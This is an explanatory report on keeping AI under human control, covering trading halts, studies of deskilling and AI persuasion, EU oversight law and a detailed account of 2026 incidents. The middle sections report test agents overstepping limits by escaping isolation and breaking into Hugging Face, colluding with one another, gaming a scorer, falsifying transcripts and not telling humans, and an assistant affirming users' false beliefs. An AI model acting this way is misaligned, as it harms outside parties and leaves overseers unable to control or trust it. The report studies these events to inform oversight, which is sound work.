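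In 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators to consider whether they needed new or different trading halts because of AI. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for a "wait and see" approach and asked for stress tests designed around AI. Price bands should still stop a sudden collapse whether the program behind it is simple or advanced, but they would not detect covert collusion.

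### When a pause works

Exchanges can halt a market, brokers can cut off a customer, and a firm can disconnect its own programs. Ordinary investors can only stay out, and many still have pensions that depend on the market. Automated trading did harm within minutes in both 2010 and 2012. The futures exchange corrected the problem in five seconds in 2010, but Knight took 45 minutes in 2012. Better rules took five weeks to three years. Among the older technologies, trading probably comes closest to a balance of control, because a computer enforces the limits as fast as other computers can break them.

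AI developers can use the same method. A company can cap an AI agent's spending or block it from deleting files without predicting what the agent will do. But pauses worked well in markets because of three conditions that often don't hold for AI.

The first is that someone can halt all the trading that matters. One exchange could halt trading in the E-Mini, but shares traded in many places, so halting them required a common rule. An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers, but not its competitors' models or copies that people have downloaded. Waiting periods for AI development would have the same problem.

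A computer can also detect harm in a market within a fraction of a second by comparing a price with a limit. It has no similar number to check when an AI assistant gives bad medical advice or an AI agent breaks into a server.

Finally, exchanges can cancel trades. They do so sparingly, and Knight had to keep most of its purchases, but the option makes the worst errors much less costly. Nobody can undo the release of stolen medical records, so a pause that comes even five seconds too late may not help.

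## Generative AI assistants at work and in learning

When a chatbot misreads a contract or gives a patient bad advice, there is no automatic halt like those in share trading, so the user has to notice the mistake. That takes knowledge of the subject and a habit of checking.

People can lose many skills without losing control. Someone with satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars (example adapted from *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). But a programmer who can no longer find errors in a program can't tell whether an assistant's code works, or manage without the assistant when it fails. Researchers call it "deskilling" when people lose the skill for a task that a machine now does. Most experiments with AI assistants have instead tested whether people who rely on an assistant acquire the skill in the first place.

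### Learning with an assistant

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in a randomised trial of AI in mathematics. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three groups of students, who practised with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints but not answers, or no AI.

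The students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test they took alone. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as students who had never used AI (KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*).

The trial covered one subject at one school, and the model behind the chatbots is now old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it would not give students more practice solving problems themselves.

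Experienced adults had a similar problem in a trial from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar code library. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half the group could use an assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

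The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors, as Anthropic reported in a post about the trial. They finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
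|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix their errors | 31 min | 24% |

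These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the curious ones might have learned more whichever way they worked. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure the effect of months of use.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, one group worked on fraction problems with an assistant that already had the answers, then lost it without warning before the last three problems. They solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

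Part of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers. A second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%. That difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipped problems could be.

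In the second experiment, 61% of participants with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Each session lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so some of the fall may be because people tried less hard rather than because they had become less able.

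Students probably ask AI for answers outside the laboratory too. Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI this way, according to FutureEd.

### Experienced doctors

Experiments with learners cannot show whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on experts comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

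Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI aid arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterward. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop and describes the result as an early signal. The study used existing records and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have been different after the aid arrived.

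Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested could still fly by hand fairly well after years of automation. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had got used to being prompted. That would be easier to reverse, but patients would miss out on treatment either way.

### Accepting wrong answers

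People can also fail to use knowledge that would help them catch an error. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. At the Wharton business school, they gave 1,372 people puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

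Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first of three experiments, people with access to a correct assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people with no assistant, and people with access to a faulty assistant scored about 15 points lower. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. In another experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them how they were doing, but a faulty assistant still lowered their scores.

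Relying on the assistant can still make sense. If those effects held whatever the error rate, the assistant would raise a person's average score if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Good assistants are right far more often than that on many tasks. This makes the problem harder to solve, because as an assistant improves, each user has less reason to check it, and fewer people are left to catch its remaining errors.

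Studies of other kinds of AI have found similar results. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. When people were better than the AI, the pair tended to do better than either alone, presumably because people could tell when to overrule the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

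Most of these experiments predate current chatbots. They also measured average performance, and a supervisor who slightly lowers the average might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. But people added most where they were better than the machine, and there will be fewer such tasks as AI improves, which is discouraging for human oversight.

### Persuasion by AI

An AI system could also talk a supervisor out of a correct objection. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people to test how persuasive current models are. Most of the researchers were from Oxford University or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

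Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

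The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed. This cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell whether their partner was making things up. A speed limit would therefore make AI less persuasive, but few users would want an assistant that takes a minute and a half to reply.

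In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Daily use of an assistant might renew the effect before it fades, but the study did not test repeated conversations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a safety inspector who expects an AI to mislead her may be harder to convince.

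### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma and colleagues studied whether people were letting an assistant judge for them in ordinary use. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or with outside academic groups. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer chatbot during one week in December 2025, checking for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions.

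Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some users described being watched or persecuted, and the assistant told them they were right. Others asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send what the assistant wrote word for word. A few later regretted it and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

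Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Severe risks of false beliefs are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 conversations with such a risk each day.

These figures describe what might happen to users, because the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted on them, and this is probably an underestimate. The classification was also rough, because although more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, the scale had only four levels.

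Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risks. Developers use ratings like these to train assistants, so training only for immediate approval may produce an assistant that encourages people to hand over their judgement. Similar conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different users were giving feedback.

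### Twice the code for the same reviewers

At work, one person often checks what another has produced with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was merge requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

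The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 code changes. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. Because other things at the company had also changed, the study more cautiously estimates that the developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by 1.46.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
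| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

If reviewers' hours do not grow and they still check everything, the time per change falls to 1 ÷ 2.09, or about 48% of what it was. A reviewer who used to spend 30 minutes on a change would have a little over 14. The median change also grew by about three-quarters, so the time per line would fall to roughly 27% of what it was.

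The company found more reviewers, but their number grew by a factor of 1.5 while the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI review more of the changes. According to the table, reviewers commented on about eight changes per developer each month before the target and about nine afterwards. People were doing about as much detailed reviewing per developer as before, while the number of changes per developer doubled.

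He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of changes that the company merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. One explanation is that much of the human review had been unnecessary and that AI reviewers replaced it well.

But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and fewer people were reading the code. These measures would also miss a security hole that nobody had exploited yet, or code that will be hard to repair three years from now. The company adopted AI unusually eagerly and set no limit on AI spending, so the doubling may be close to the most a firm could expect.

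### Designs that preserve skill

The Turkish trial shows that a company can prevent much of the harm to learning by changing what its assistant does, but the hint-giving chatbot didn't improve students' mathematics more than ordinary practice did. Results were somewhat better in a randomised study in an American school district, where Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that AI tutoring can improve on standard educational software if it turns students' mistakes into chances to learn.

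The best results may come when people do the work themselves and an AI coaches them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person past about 84% of the original group. According to the review, the reason for the improvement is still uncertain because such trials assign people a type of assistant and rarely observe how they think.

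Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to do this with 199 people, including making them decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately got the suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own thinking made them hand less work to an AI assistant. Neither result shows that people keep their skills over months of use.

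Schools and employers can also test people without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an online programming contest site that does not enforce a ban on AI. Two users can produce equally good work there even if only one has learned to program. Yao compared their records with the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing. The study is observational, and elite programmers are an unusual group.

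### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess people for loans. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. For facial recognition and similar ways of identifying people at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

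Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a week earlier, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 does not cover most of the assistants in the studies above, because helping a student with homework or writing ordinary business software is not a high-risk use.

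There is no direct evidence yet of how well Article 14 works, but the experiments suggest that giving someone the power to reject an answer is not enough. Shaw and Nave's participants could ignore the assistant, but payment and feedback did not stop them from accepting wrong answers, so a reminder about automation bias is unlikely to do so. Requiring two people to check a match may help less than it seems if both see the AI's answer before they judge the photographs.

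Oversight is more promising when people know more than the system does, have time to check its output, and form their own view before seeing it. A regulator could include these conditions in its definition of "effective" oversight. For example, it could ask employers to insert known errors into the cases staff review and count how many they catch, or to limit how many cases each person handles in a day. A rule requiring only a human signature would have been easy to meet at the company He and colleagues studied, where reviewers approved about half of all changes without writing a comment.

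### Who can correct AI assistants

Anyone can close a chatbot, but an employee who has been told to double her output may not feel free to, and her employer decides how much checking of the chatbot's work to pay for. The companies that make AI assistants have the most power because they decide how the assistants work. People who still have the skills to do a task themselves can easily do without an assistant, but this is much harder for people who never learned those skills.

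The experiments found effects after as little as 15 minutes, and the Polish study found them after three months, but research and law take years. Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in 2023, and by the time a journal published it in 2025, newer models had replaced the one they tested. The EU adopted its oversight duty in 2024 and will start to apply it at the end of 2027. The harm so far is mostly gradual and reversible, so slow correction is less dangerous here than it was for nuclear weapons or trading. But when experienced staff retire, an employer may find that their successors never learned to do the work unaided.

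Nothing has yet restored control in general, but several cheap remedies are available. Developers can offer assistants that give hints, schools can hold exams without AI, and employers can reserve time for careful review. The main obstacle is that users and firms often prefer assistants that do the work for them, so regulators may have to insist on the alternatives, as they did with manual flying practice for pilots.

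## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can do harm before anyone relies on its answer, sometimes on other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the isolated environment it had built for them and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

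Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. However, OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could remove anything not already public.

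### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to measure how well its models can hack before deciding what safeguards they need, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied on isolation to prevent harm. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could fetch software from a shared internal service.

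About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with more safeguards.

Persistence was a problem because some of the tasks probably had no solution, and agents that could not succeed in the intended way looked for another way. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

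### How 1,200 agents came to work together

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on the shared service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results might help the others.

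Early on, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had got it. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their method as well as the flag. The agents spent days trying to fool this nonexistent check, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

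The two reports differ slightly on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for answers to the tasks, while METR thinks most agents were looking for information about the scorer. METR had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The system labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. An agent could have both aims, and METR had no time to check the labels carefully. Neither aim required doing damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

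OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. Developers train agents partly by rewarding success, and an agent may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that agents had probed their surroundings for such shortcuts more often as training went on. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and it thinks they carried the habit of working together over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

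This is close to what Wiener warned about in 1960. OpenAI wanted agents that could solve hard problems, but its training also rewarded agents that got the answer without solving the problem.

### Objections that rarely changed anything

AI models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought that people can read later. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated the message as permission and went ahead.

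A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Other agents set inconsistent limits. When one asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, although agents in the same group were using computers they had broken into.

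None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some of these wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had nobody to report to. OpenAI now says it is training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. That seems worth doing, but an agent that writes that it should not continue and then continues has a different problem from one that has no information about whom to ask.

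Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The alterations it found were all small tests, and the agents seem to have wanted to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. But METR found the altered entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

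The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. METR caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had sometimes lied. People may therefore have to supervise AI agents using AI analysis that they cannot fully trust.

### Who noticed, and when

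The table combines the dates in the reports by OpenAI and METR with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents, during training | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared software service | An alarm went off, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
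| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Another alarm led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
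| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked the two cases, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong before Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack and stop it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved only after the alarm on 19 July, when it found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved.

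Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's team noticed the unauthorised internet access 55 days before the company understood what its agents had done. By 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the managers who handled the failure of 4 July did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

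Knight Capital's technicians had made a similar mistake in 2012, when they left a faulty system connected while they looked for the fault. OpenAI's staff had much longer to decide, and stopping an internal test would have cost far less than halting a broker's trading.

Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, they moved too fast for this kind of deliberation. On 11 July they were sharing its internal login details 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alarm at OpenAI and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, and took control of the research computers.

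Luck may have shortened the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including some of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Activity was already much lower by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### Limited damage

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests, according to a passage quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

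The agents could have done more harm. One obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It wrote that this was not part of its task and posed "huge ethical risks" (in METR's paraphrase), and as far as METR knows, it left the machines alone. That is reassuring about this agent's training, but the machines were safe at that moment because of the agent's choice, and no person was in a position to stop the agent.

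Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police or other authorities before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why US authorities were not charging OpenAI under computer fraud law. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread across the early internet, and thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

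### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). People had set up these tests wrongly, whereas OpenAI had deliberately built and checked its isolation, and the agents found flaws in it that nobody knew about.

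In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute also found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all with the models' safeguards switched off.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, after tightening its controls. An agent in a training run got past the restrictions on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the affected run, according to its own report, as described in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Some press reports claimed that a shut-off had failed, but that would not show that people had lost the ability to end the run, since they may still be able to do so when an automatic control fails.

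The company disclosed the incident within five days. In the summer, its public statement had come eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. The faster disclosure is one sign that its monitoring had improved, although a single agent talking to a chatbot is also much easier to investigate than 1,200 agents attacking another company.

### Pauses and closer monitoring

After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the research model, cut its test environments off from most of the internet and brought in outside security experts. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to *Improving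 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September, OpenAI went further and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India linked the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to cases that summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

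OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that a company will give up something valuable to keep control of its agents. But OpenAI alone made the decision, and a financially weaker company might have released the model.

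The most important lasting change is probably in monitoring. OpenAI already used AI systems to read the chains of thought of many of its agents, but not in the test that led to the attack. It now requires this in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor flags something, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it.

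OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company had improved the monitors using records from the incident, so they would be expected to do well on it. The monitors also have to catch signs before a break-in, because a one-hour response would have been too slow on 11 July if the first alarm had come when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

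They also depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its outputs and reasoning. The agents made extensive efforts to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning. If a developer trained a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the same monitors might find nothing.

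### How often agents do this

Nobody knows how often AI agents exceed their instructions, and the available figures vary widely. The AI Security Institute's 10 runs out of 122 are about 8%, but because of chance alone, the true rate for similar tests could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15%. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% joined the message board, but over 90% of the agents that had already spent hours on the board joined the attack. All of these figures come from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and none of them shows how an ordinary customer's agent will behave.

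OpenAI has tried to measure how much safeguards help. In a test it created after the attack, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to break into surrounding systems with ChatGPT's usual instructions as without them. The result is encouraging, but the company describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

A useful base rate would start with a count of all runs, including uneventful ones, just as airlines compare accidents with flights. Companies would have to agree on what counts as an incident, since querying a chatbot without permission is much less serious than breaking into another company. They would also have to report which safeguards were on and how many incidents their monitors miss. They could estimate the number missed by planting known violations.

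Under the rule used above for quiet years, a company would need about 300,000 runs without a break-in to show that fewer than one run in 100,000 leads to one. If its monitors catch only half of all break-ins, it would need about 600,000 runs without a detected one. Both figures assume that one agent's behaviour does not affect another's. In July it plainly did, so the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are better evidence of one large failure than of 700 separate ones.

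METR has called for independent inquiries into incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, according to The Decoder. These would establish which training caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR's own inquiry could not cover these questions because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the causes in training, the planned remedies and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

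### Whether control is slipping

One reading of these events is that the safety process worked. The companies were testing or training models, often with safeguards off, to learn what the models might do. They found the problems, disclosed them and delayed their work, and the known harm was small. OpenAI's report describes no agent that kept running after staff tried to shut it down.

This fairly describes how the incidents ended, but it gives OpenAI too much credit for July. Hugging Face detected the attack, many of the agents had stopped for unknown reasons, and some of the restraint came from the agents. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The harm was limited largely because the agents' goal was trivial, and the same weeks of inattention could have been disastrous with a different goal.

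OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any day from May onwards, so it would go too far to say that people have already lost control of AI agents. The company lacked a clear view of what its agents were doing and a rule requiring staff to act on what they did see. Both are easier to provide than a working off switch would be if the agents had learned to resist one. But agents are becoming more capable, and the incident of 20 September shows that better security does not stay ahead of them for long without further work.

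### Stopping agents in time

The company that ran the agents had almost all the power to stop them. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test and did not know the test existed. The same is true of anyone else whose systems an agent might reach.

The attack caused harm within minutes or hours, while correction took two days at Hugging Face and more than a week at OpenAI, or about two months counting from the first signs in May. This was far from a balance of control, although the slow start gave OpenAI several chances to step in before anyone outside the company was harmed.

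Cutting off access and shutting down the model ended the July incident. It is too early to say that control has been restored for good, since OpenAI had to pause again in September and then shelved a model that did not stay within its limits. The pauses allowed time for better isolation and monitoring, and any company that runs AI agents on its own computers can use both.

They are much less useful against models that anyone can download. OpenAI expects some of these models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Someone who deliberately uses one to attack a company will not shut it down when an alarm goes off, so the company will have to detect and stop the attack itself, as Hugging Face did.

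## Supercomputers and chips as a point of control

Switching off the computers that run an AI agent stops it, however capable it is, at least until someone runs a copy elsewhere. Copying a model is easy, but the chips that train and run it are expensive, difficult to make and, in large numbers, hard to hide. This is why many proposals for controlling AI begin with compute.

More compute also makes AI harder to control, because developers can train more capable models and run more copies of them. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world has about 20 million AI chips and is on course for about 200 million by the end of 2028. The number of people who can check what AI systems are doing is unlikely to grow tenfold in that time.

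### From Summit to Colossus 2

In January 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which a US government laboratory used for science. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built to train AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed of leading machines multiplied by about 2.5 each year between those dates. Each year, owners used 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. Power needs doubled every year.

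| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, 2025 | Colossus 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | about 550,000 or more |
| Speed compared with Summit | 1 | over 50 | roughly 300 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 946 MW, without cooling |

The chip count for Colossus 2 comes from Musk, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. The jump from Summit to Colossus is smaller than six years of growth at 2.5 times a year would give because Summit was unusually large for its time.

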